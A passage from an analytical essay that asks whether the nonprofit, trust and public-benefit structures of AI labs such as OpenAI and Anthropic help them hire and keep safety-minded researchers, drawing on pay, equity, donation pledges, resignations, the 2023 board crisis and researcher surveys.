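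Retention since 2025 will be even harder to interpret because staff at both companies would lose so much by leaving. Companies usually release a stock grant in stages over about four years, and an employee who leaves forfeits whatever hasn't been released. If a quarter of the $1 million grant from September 2025 had been released by the first day of trading, the researcher would have forfeited $7.2 million by resigning that evening. The limits on selling are a weaker reason to stay, since people who leave can generally keep the shares they already own. Fore reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. If many resign once they can sell the remainder, that might mean the mission had mattered less to them than the money, or only that they no longer needed a job.

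### Giving the money away

Anthropic's employees have pledged a large amount of stock to charity. About half of them take part in the company's donation program, according to Canelakes. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge. At a share price of $95, *TechCrunch* estimated the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and Anthropic's match at about $53 billion. At those figures, employees would be giving away a little under a tenth of their equity.

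People who give away a fortune probably care about more than money, and their giving is better evidence of this than an interview answer, but it does not show that they accepted less pay to join. A researcher who wants to fund malaria prevention might choose the best-paid job because it lets them give more. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported interest from nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare. Many of the donors may therefore have goals that have little to do with AI safety.

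For a donor, the match is also part of the pay. Suppose Maya has $1 million of stock and wants to give away $400,000. With a three-to-one match, charities receive $1.6 million and she keeps $600,000. Leaving taxes aside, she would need $2.2 million of stock to do the same at a laboratory with no match. If she refused a rival's offer of $2 million, she would seem to have given up $1 million for Anthropic's mission, although by staying she could keep the same $600,000 and get more money to charity. A colleague who did not plan to donate would not benefit from the match and would have taken the rival's offer.

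The program may therefore help Anthropic recruit generous people without raising everyone's salary. Any company can match donations, so the program does not require a trust or a public benefit corporation. The match is also less generous for new recruits than it was for early ones. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate, but newer staff may be just as generous, since longer-serving staff have much more stock to pledge.

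Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest promise, each pledging to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Each would still have about $4 billion. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing described the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and no law obliges the founders to keep it. Their interest in charity predates the money. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, recalled that he and Amodei spent a car ride as doctoral students discussing which causes could do the most good.

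The pledge might reassure a recruit, because a founder who will give most of the money away gains less by putting profit before safety. It would be much more reassuring if the founders had already transferred the shares. As long as they can change their minds, the pledge is closer to a mission statement than to the restrictions Glaeser and Shleifer described.

OpenAI seems to have published no comparable figures on its employees' giving, so donations cannot show which company's staff care more about a mission.

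### Is there a discount, and is it for the structure?

OpenAI probably did hire some of its first researchers for less than they could have earned elsewhere. Zaremba's case is the clearest evidence, and Sutskever's account also supports this. The cases of Schulman and Goodfellow show that such pay cuts were far from universal, and the cut researchers would accept was evidently not large enough for OpenAI to hire everyone it wanted. There are too few cases to estimate the compensating wage differential for the laboratory as a whole.

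The public data do not establish that researchers at either company gave up pay in the years since. Some researchers at Anthropic very likely turned down higher offers from Meta, and some of them probably believed they were losing money by staying. But without knowing the terms of the offers and roughly what each person expected from their stock, we can explain their refusals about as well by a financial motive as by an idealistic one. High pay does not rule out a sacrifice, since rivals' offers push pay up.

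Legal structure could account for only part of any pay discount, and the data don't separate its effect from that of the rest of the job. The changes in OpenAI's own structure were the best opportunities to isolate that effect. If researchers valued nonprofit control, OpenAI should have had to pay them more once it loosened that control, and its pay did rise after 2019 and again in 2025. But the first change also allowed it to offer equity, and the second came just after Meta had started bidding for its staff, so pay would have risen both times even if researchers didn't care about nonprofit control.

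A laboratory could get better evidence from an experiment like Burbano's. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its candidates how its board is elected, then ask all of them what pay they would accept. This would cost very little, and if the two groups gave the same figure, the laboratory would know that its structure was not saving it money on pay.

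## What did staff do when the structures were tested or changed?

If a mission-bound structure kept safety-minded researchers at a company, weakening it should have led some of them to resign or protest, or forced the company to pay them more. How many would react depends on how much they liked the job beforehand, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence that staff did not care about the structure. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000, could earn $500,000 at an ordinary laboratory, and would value certainty about the mission at $400,000 a year. If they think the mission has a 70% chance of holding, the job is worth $680,000 a year to them. A legal change that lowers the chance to 50% still leaves the job worth $600,000, so they may complain but they will stay. Without a raise, they will leave only if the chance falls below 25%, and at 20% a raise of $20,000 would be enough to keep them.

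Resignations can mislead too, because a researcher's estimate also falls when managers break a promise or neglect safety work, even if the charter stays the same. The best way to separate the effect of managers' conduct from that of a change in structure is to compare when people left, and what they complained about, with what had just changed.

### Anthropic's founders left for a weaker legal form

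In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. They expected their new project to involve less product development and more research. Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others soon left, and the project became Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, a company under nonprofit control with capped returns, and formed a public benefit corporation with no cap. OpenAI had loosened its structure 21 months earlier, when it created the capped-profit company. That change probably didn't drive them out, since they chose an even looser form, although the documents for Anthropic's first major investment did provide for a forerunner of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

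Dario Amodei has denied that he left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its move into commercial products. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described a disagreement over how to do these things carefully and honestly, and wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He later told an interviewer that there was no point arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Daniela Amodei described the departure more gently, saying that the group was "running towards something versus running away from something" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

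*The Wall Street Journal* gave a less flattering account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. It reported that the leaders fought over power and credit as well as safety. Amodei wanted to keep Greg Brockman away from the language models, and felt that Altman played down Amodei's contribution. His doubts went back to 2017, when he considered quitting because Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. OpenAI was still purely a charity at the time, so its legal form had not settled his worries about what its leaders might do.

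When Altman asked Amodei to stay in 2020, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board. He may have wanted a way to raise safety concerns with the board, which was legally responsible for the mission, but the arrangement would also have made him independent of Altman. In the weeks before he left, he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies with "public-good" companies and recommended a mix of 75% public good and 25% market. This mix concerned what a laboratory should work on, and either legal form would have allowed it.

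Founders also need a legal guarantee less than recruits do, because they know their own intentions and will be in charge. The group's departure is good evidence that trust in leaders can matter more than a company's legal structure, at least to people who know the leaders well.

### In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff opposed its board

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of its 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

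The threat to join Microsoft, an ordinary company that answers to its shareholders, suggests that hardly any staff cared about nonprofit control, but the wording of their letter makes this less clear. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the staff as refusing to work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They wanted Altman back and new independent directors, but did not ask for an end to nonprofit control. A researcher who valued the structure but distrusted the people in charge of it could have signed in good conscience.

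The staff also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had a point, because their duty was to the charity's purpose and employees with equity had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. Almost all the staff objected when the board appeared ready to act on that agreement.

Employees had a financial reason to sign. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to close in early December. According to Fortune (2023), the deal was almost certain to collapse without Altman. Someone who expected to sell $1 million of stock within weeks had a strong motive to sign, whatever they thought of the board. Researchers also had other job options. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the pay and equity of any who resigned,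 according to another Fortune (2023) article.

Many who signed the open letter did not want to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed a Business Insider report that staff thought Microsoft was bureaucratic and worried about losing money by moving there. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, wrote that a former employee called the threat a bluff and that others had felt pressure to sign. Because the board gave in, it is unknown how many would have left. Signing demanded less of staff than resigning, so the letter is a poor measure of what they would have given up.

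Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, thought many employees backed him out of fear. In Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said they had seen him retaliate against people. Toner has her own decision to defend, but refusing to sign the letter must have felt risky once hundreds of colleagues had signed. Ilya Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal.

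The directors had also given staff little reason to support them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they were reluctant to reveal why they had acted, and executives at one meeting gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign. A researcher who would have accepted losses for the sake of safety could not tell whether safety was the reason. The later review attributed the directors' action to a breakdown in trust, which suggests that safety was not the reason.

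Any of these motives could have led someone to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered most. Some safety-minded researchers evidently signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, later estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term safety of AGI. Only 23 employees did not sign, so at least seven or so of that group must have signed, assuming all 30 were on staff at the time.

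The letter also showed that although the charity controlled OpenAI's models and money, it could not stop people from leaving. If most of the staff had left, hardly anyone would have remained to improve the models. A board in this industry can therefore use its legal powers only if enough of the staff will accept the result. Besley and Ghatak predicted that committed staff would resist a change of mission, but OpenAI's staff claimed to be defending the mission against the directors who were legally responsible for it.

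### Almost half of the AGI safety staff left in 2024

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. Those who had left included John Schulman, Todor Markov, and the two leaders of a team working on how to control superintelligent systems, Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo had resigned in April. If his count is right, nearly half the group left within months, while SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of all OpenAI staff left within two years of joining. But his count is approximate, and he was a critic of the company. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety.

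At the time, OpenAI still had its nonprofit board, its Charter and its cap on returns, and it did not propose the restructuring until December. The people who left mostly complained about priorities. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinating their resignations.

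He could not speak for all of them. Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever's statement suggested he was not leaving over safety. Schulman soon left Anthropic too, for another opportunity he found "extremely compelling". Some safety researchers stayed at OpenAI and moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

One of Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving did involve governance. He had considered leaving OpenAI before November 2023, but the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Those directors may have helped to keep him there until then. The rules stayed the same after their removal, but different people would apply them, and a recruit who had read only the Charter would not have noticed the change.

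### OpenAI made it expensive to criticize the company

Other people may have left for similar reasons without saying so. According to The Decoder's account of Markov's declaration, departing staff would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifetime agreement not to criticize OpenAI. Someone with $2 million of equity would have had to give it up to say publicly that they had lost faith in the board. The lack of public protest before the practice came to light in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what former staff believed.

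The agreements also made it harder for recruits to judge OpenAI. Former employees are among the few people who can tell an outsider whether a company takes its mission seriously. If they stay silent, a weak structure can attract idealistic people for longer.

In 2019 OpenAI had asked its staff to accept that the mission might have to come before their equity, but it was now using that equity to protect its reputation. Markov's loss of faith in the Charter shows that misconduct by leaders can discredit a commitment even when its terms have not changed.

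### Former staff protested against the restructuring

OpenAI's December 2024 plan is the best test of whether staff cared about legal form, because it would have ended nonprofit control. At least 16 former employees formally opposed it. Twelve submitted the brief in Musk's case, and *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) lists four others among the signatories of the April 2025 open letter to the attorneys general. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, also warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control.

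These people had already left when they objected to the legal change itself. Leike resigned over OpenAI's priorities while the nonprofit was still in control, and he had joined Anthropic, which is also a PBC, by the time he said the change was "not what I signed up for."

Employees who were still at OpenAI had more to lose by speaking out. They also stood to gain from the plan, because it removed the cap on what their shares could pay. Suppose a researcher's stake could pay at most $5 million under the cap, but would pay $20 million without it if OpenAI did extremely well. If the researcher thought the chance of that was 10%, removing the cap would raise the stake's expected value by $1.5 million. By comparison, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in the chance that the mission would hold costs the researcher in the opening example only $80,000 a year. The final version of the plan also kept the nonprofit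 in control, which gave employees less to object to.

Several senior people did leave around that time. TechBriefly (2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report, based on ten current and former employees, that linked the departures to a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years to do research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the month before the restructuring was complete, citing a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, joined Anthropic. Tworek and Cunningham gave reasons related to their work, and neither mentioned the nonprofit.

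### Anthropic dropped a promise in 2026 but kept its structure

In early 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company dropped its pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, and blamed competition and a lack of regulation.

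The pledge, Anthropic's best-known safety promise, was a company policy, so Anthropic could weaken it without altering its charter or the trust. Amodei had told Lex Fridman in 2024 that the trust checked the policy, and that nobody should rely on AI companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own. The change supported his second point. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board soon after the change, in April 2026, which strengthened Anthropic's legal structure on paper.

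Critics thought the company was abandoning its safety-first identity, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reported no resignations over the change. Staff may have agreed that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals continued. Amodei also worked hard to keep their support. He said he spent up to 40% of his time on the company's culture, and he addressed the whole staff every two weeks. Anyone who resigned in protest would have had to give up equity that was rising quickly in value.

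Many of Anthropic's current employees never relied on the pledge. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that median employee tenure was about nine months at the time of the listing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026)). If he is right, around half of the staff joined after the change or not long before it. His figure is rough, but it fits the company's growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the headcount at 2,500 in June, and it had reached about 5,300 by November. Anthropic still hired thousands of people after dropping the pledge, though nobody has shown how many of them were safety-minded.

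### Jacob Coxon resigned before he owned any Anthropic stock

The resignation that drew the most attention came during this rapid growth, when Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

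Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their stock. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the stock went to zero. Giving up a grant by choice, as Coxon did, is much stronger evidence of conviction than an answer to that question. However, the size of his grant is not public, and he still held equity in OpenAI.

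Neither the trust nor the scaling policy seems to explain his decision. He must have joined around May, after Anthropic dropped its pledge and shortly after the trust's appointees became a majority. That majority lapsed when a director resigned, but he did not give this as a reason. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to.

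Coxon also believed that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). No trust or charity inside the company could have answered that objection, since a researcher who shares his view would want a government or another public body to have a say.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he thought the company was "trying its best", and he stayed. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

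Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, under the same legal structure, and had similar fears, but they made opposite choices. They seem to have disagreed about whether a careful company should stay in the race. Hubinger defended his employer by pointing to its efforts and did not mention its trustees.

### Staff at both companies fear that profit will win

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the companies should stop training new models, and researchers with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit first.

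Mission-bound structures exist to prevent that. A committee of OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees can only advise the company or replace directors. If employees relied on these powers, OpenAI's staff should have been less worried than Anthropic's. Mills reported the fear at both companies, but she did not say how many of her sources came from each, and some worked at neither, so a more even sample might have shown a difference.

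OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking people to trust their conduct. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The employees in Mills's report voiced their fears, but none is reported to have resigned over them. They may have been waiting for their stock, or have thought they could do more good inside. Some may have hoped the directors would step in.

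### Few known departures after the listing

Anthropic's listing on November 19 made many employees rich, which gave them a new reason to reconsider their jobs. Palazzolo raised the possibility of an exodus that morning in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* There had been no sign of one by early December. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) relayed a rumor that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who had worked on Anthropic's coding product and had already announced his departure, was joining OpenAI. One engineer's rumored move is almost no evidence about safety-minded researchers. Only two weeks had passed, and employees could not yet sell most of their shares.

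The reaction outside the company was stronger. On the day of the listing, about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices against the race to build more powerful AI (Digital Journal, *'We don't want to die'*, 2026). Coxon spoke to them. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) found that some prominent people in AI safety who had once been friendly to Anthropic now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had signed the brief against that company's restructuring, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Former employees said Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision.

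Such criticism could affect recruitment before it affects retention. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and hiring more people from it would be harder if their friends advised them not to join. Current employees can weigh the criticism against what they see at work.

### Structure may matter more before someone joins

The table compares what had changed legally with what people objected to.

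| Event | Change in legal structure | Main objection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founding, 2020–2021 | None since 2019 | OpenAI's leaders and priorities | More than ten people left |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | None | The board's decision | 747 staff threatened to leave |
| Safety departures, 2024 | None, but new directors | Priorities and leaders | About 14 of 30 left |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | Weaker nonprofit control, no cap | The legal change | At least 16 former staff protested |
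| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2026 | None | The dropped pledge | Criticism, but no reported resignations |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | None | The race to build superintelligence | One researcher left |

OpenAI employees reacted far more strongly to leaders and priorities than to changes in the legal structure. The largest waves of departures and threats to quit came when the legal structure had not recently changed. The restructuring provoked objections to the legal change, but mostly from people who no longer worked there.

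One explanation is that recruits have little evidence besides the structure, while employees can watch what the company does. Suppose the mission has a 70% chance of holding under sincere leaders and a 30% chance under insincere ones. If a recruit thinks the leaders are 50% likely to be sincere without a binding structure and 80% likely with one, the structure raises the recruit's estimate that the mission will hold from 50% to 62%. If certainty that the mission will hold is worth $400,000 a year to the recruit, that increase adds $48,000 a year to the value of the job.

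Both recruits join, and over the next two years each sees managers turn down three reasonable requests from the safety team. If each refusal is three times as likely under insincere leaders, the employee who was impressed by the structure now puts the chance that the mission will hold at about 0.35, and the other at about 0.31. The structure's contribution has shrunk to about $15,000 a year, because both employees have learned much more about the leaders from the three refusals than from the charter.

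This applies to a structure that only shows what the leaders intend. A structure that could force insincere leaders to keep to the mission would still be very valuable to an employee who had stopped trusting them. OpenAI's staff had reason to doubt that their structure could do this after November 2023, when the board had to reverse its most important decision. Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a comparable test in public.

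When safety-minded people lost confidence in OpenAI, Anthropic often hired them. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved there, as did Coxon, who later left the industry. A laboratory that disappoints its safety researchers can help a rival recruit, even if the rival's legal structure is no stricter.

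## Would an ordinary company have attracted the same researchers?

Google DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, although it belongs to a shareholder-owned company and no charity or trust limits its pursuit of profit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind is therefore the closest example of a company with a similar mission but without the legal structure.

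If DeepMind can hire safety researchers, most of them evidently don't need a mission-bound structure, but it could still matter to some. Suppose 15 of 100 capable safety researchers looking for jobs would refuse to work for a company that answers only to its shareholders. DeepMind could still fill a team of 50 from the other 85. OpenAI and Anthropic could choose from all 100, and the extra 15 might include some of the best.

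### DeepMind's founders asked for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to the feature *DeepMind and Google*. The founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive, told The Guardian that the board had been convened, but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. DeepMind refused to name the board's members, so a recruit could not judge whether they would overrule Google.

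*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report that the founders later sought a separate legal structure, proposing a partial spinout or a legal form that nonprofit groups use. They reportedly thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, leaving DeepMind with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

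DeepMind's talks about becoming independent failed in 2021, ending the hopes of anyone who had joined expecting independence. There seems to be no report of safety researchers leaving in response, and in May 2022 DeepMind was hiring for two safety teams. But the talks had mostly taken place in private, so probably few recruits were counting on them to succeed.

### DeepMind recruits on its record and resources

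Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, was already committed to safety research when he joined. He had taken it up as a doctoral student at Berkeley, according to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by CHAI, the academic center where he worked. His hiring posts are the best evidence of what DeepMind offers researchers with that commitment.

In a February 2025 post for Google DeepMind, Shah answered four common doubts about working there: whether the company took AGI safety seriously, whether bureaucracy slowed research, whether the engineering tools were poor, and whether the safety team got enough computing power. He did not discuss who owned or controlled DeepMind, which suggests that candidates seldom raised this as a separate objection.

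Shah answered the first doubt by citing DeepMind's record. Its founders took an interest in AGI safety in 2010, when being publicly associated with the subject hurt a researcher's prospects. This resembles a signal in Spence's sense, because founders who didn't care about safety would have had little reason to risk their reputations. Shah also cited the safety team's growth and the safety framework that Google had published after long internal consultation. He conceded that not everyone with a say at Google took AGI safety seriously, and that more immediate problems could take priority over it.

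In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) gave much the same reasons to join: useful work, support from leaders, access to frontier models, computing power and good colleagues. They presented Google's ownership as an advantage, saying that its reputation for responsibility gives its safety practices more influence on policy. They did not mention an ethics board.

They also screen candidates for fit with their mission, looking for people who think that AGI may come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Applicants explain in a paragraph why they want to join, and those without relevant experience need to say why they are changing direction. An ordinary company can evidently select for beliefs about safety much as Anthropic does.

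DeepMind could still be at some disadvantage in hiring. Shah wrote in 2025 that people were by far his team's scarcest resource. He thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as DeepMind's until its safety staff began to leave. A larger team at Anthropic would fit the idea that structure helps with hiring, but OpenAI had the strictest structure of the three and no larger a team than DeepMind. Team size also depends on how many people each company is willing to pay for.

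Working conditions may differ too. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relays that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources, although Shah wrote that none of his team's projects was short of computing power. Outside assessors still rate DeepMind close to its mission-bound rivals. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, again ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind highest.

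### A company with one goal, and one that dropped its legal form

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The founders said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not mention a charity, a trust or any other legal limit on what investors could demand.

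SSI made about as strong a promise as a company can make without a binding structure, so we could learn a lot from its hiring about how much researchers value such a structure. If safety-minded researchers turned down Anthropic to join SSI, they probably cared more about Sutskever or SSI's single goal than about a trust like Anthropic's. But SSI has disclosed very little about its staff, and there seems to be no public evidence of which researchers it competed for or what they gave up to join.

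Elon Musk's company xAI had a weak mission-bound structure for about a year. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, roughly the state's version of a PBC, in April. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", with no reference to AI safety. It gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing the change.

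For at least a year after dropping its benefit corporation status, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation. Lawyers missed the change too. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* discussed xAI's benefit corporation strategy. It also mentioned OpenAI's restructuring plans, so it was apparently written after xAI had dropped the status. Because candidates didn't know about the change until the news came out in August 2025, xAI's hiring in the meantime does not show whether they cared.

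According to *xAI (company)*, Musk started xAI with eleven researchers, including Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind. Some had probably agreed to join before the company became a benefit corporation, since it did so only about a month after registering. It is not publicly known how many of xAI's later recruits were safety-minded.

### Researchers trusted OpenAI about as much as DeepMind

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) asked AI researchers how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organizations from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

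| Organization | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Nongovernmental scientific organizations | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

OpenAI scored highest for trust among the companies, but its lead over DeepMind was small enough to be due to chance. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had created its capped-profit company six months earlier. Google and Facebook, both ordinary companies, were almost six times as far apart as OpenAI and DeepMind, so reputation seems to have mattered much more than legal form. Researchers trusted scientific organizations considerably more than the companies, so they may value independence from profit but have doubted that OpenAI had it.

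In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, nonprofits such as OpenAI and technology companies in general also received the same average score, 1.44.

These surveys predate Anthropic, and trusting an organization is different from wanting to work there. But 31% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Many researchers evidently have limits on what they will help build, whoever owns the company.

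Recent surveys of job preferences cover broader groups. IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025) reported that AI professionals consider job security, work–life balance, and competitive pay and benefits very important to long-term satisfaction. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Of six listed factors, pay ranked highest on average (2.31) and ethical concerns ranked lowest (5.01). One respondent described a compensating wage differential, writing that an application was "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

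Few of these students will become leading AI researchers. The survey covered military work, labor conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not catastrophic risks from AI. The average could also hide a committed minority, which would matter to an employer looking for only a few dozen safety-minded researchers. If one respondent in ten ranked ethics first and the others gave it an average rank of about 5.5, the overall result would be nearly the same.

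### Career advisers put conduct ahead of legal form

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, gives safety-minded candidates more specific advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024 and edited since). It warns readers away from most jobs at these companies unless they trust "the leadership and structures" enough to feel very good about the company's influence.

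The advice is more permissive about jobs in safety research, security and governance, which can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. A researcher joining DeepMind's safety team therefore has less reason to ask who controls Google than an engineer working to make its models more capable. If corporate structure attracts anyone, it may be safety-minded people in jobs like the engineer's, and DeepMind's hiring posts for safety researchers are little evidence about them.

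80,000 Hours treats OpenAI's structure mainly as a cause for concern, citing Altman's apparent willingness to take the staff to Microsoft in 2023 and the later restructuring plan. It advises candidates to judge a company's intentions by costly evidence, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and not to rely on statements by the company or its staff. This is close to Spence's test for a signal, but a company can pass it without a trust. 80,000 Hours also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike.

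The organization discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The article nonetheless cites an outside ranking, by AI Lab Watch, that put Anthropic first for avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind.

Other advisers reject all the laboratories. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good, partly because it helps the companies sell their products. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* objects that no laboratory has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people. Having a trust or charity in its structure would not help a company recruit a candidate who agreed with either argument.

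*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists what one recruit considered before accepting a job on a laboratory's safety team, including access to models, talented colleagues, pay, prestige, limits on publishing and the danger that the company would use safety research for publicity. The list does not mention legal structure, though the recruit thought that trust in a laboratory's leaders should affect how much to worry about publicity. A commenter argued that safety-focused people should be willing to work even at OpenAI, "let alone the much better DeepMind or Anthropic", which ranks DeepMind, a unit of Google, above OpenAI, a company under nonprofit control.

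### Five other reasons to join

Researchers who mainly want computing power would probably prefer a frontier laboratory to a charity with a stricter structure but fewer resources. They can choose between the two, since nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research also work on AI safety. The recruit who published the list thought many more people wanted to join laboratories' safety teams than the teams could hire, so researchers do seem to favor laboratories. But laboratories also offer better pay and more prestige, so it is hard to tell how much of their appeal comes from computing power.

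If researchers follow strong colleagues, they should move in groups, and as readily to looser corporate structures as to stricter ones. Anthropic's founders and the three Zurich researchers who went to Meta moved as groups to looser structures, which fits this explanation better than a preference for legal safeguards. But friends may also move together because they share a view of the mission, so the influence of colleagues is hard to separate from that of the mission.

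If freedom to publish decided where researchers work, they would avoid employers that restrict it, whatever their legal form. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. According to Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), the same study found that researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Many evidently gave up some publishing for other benefits.

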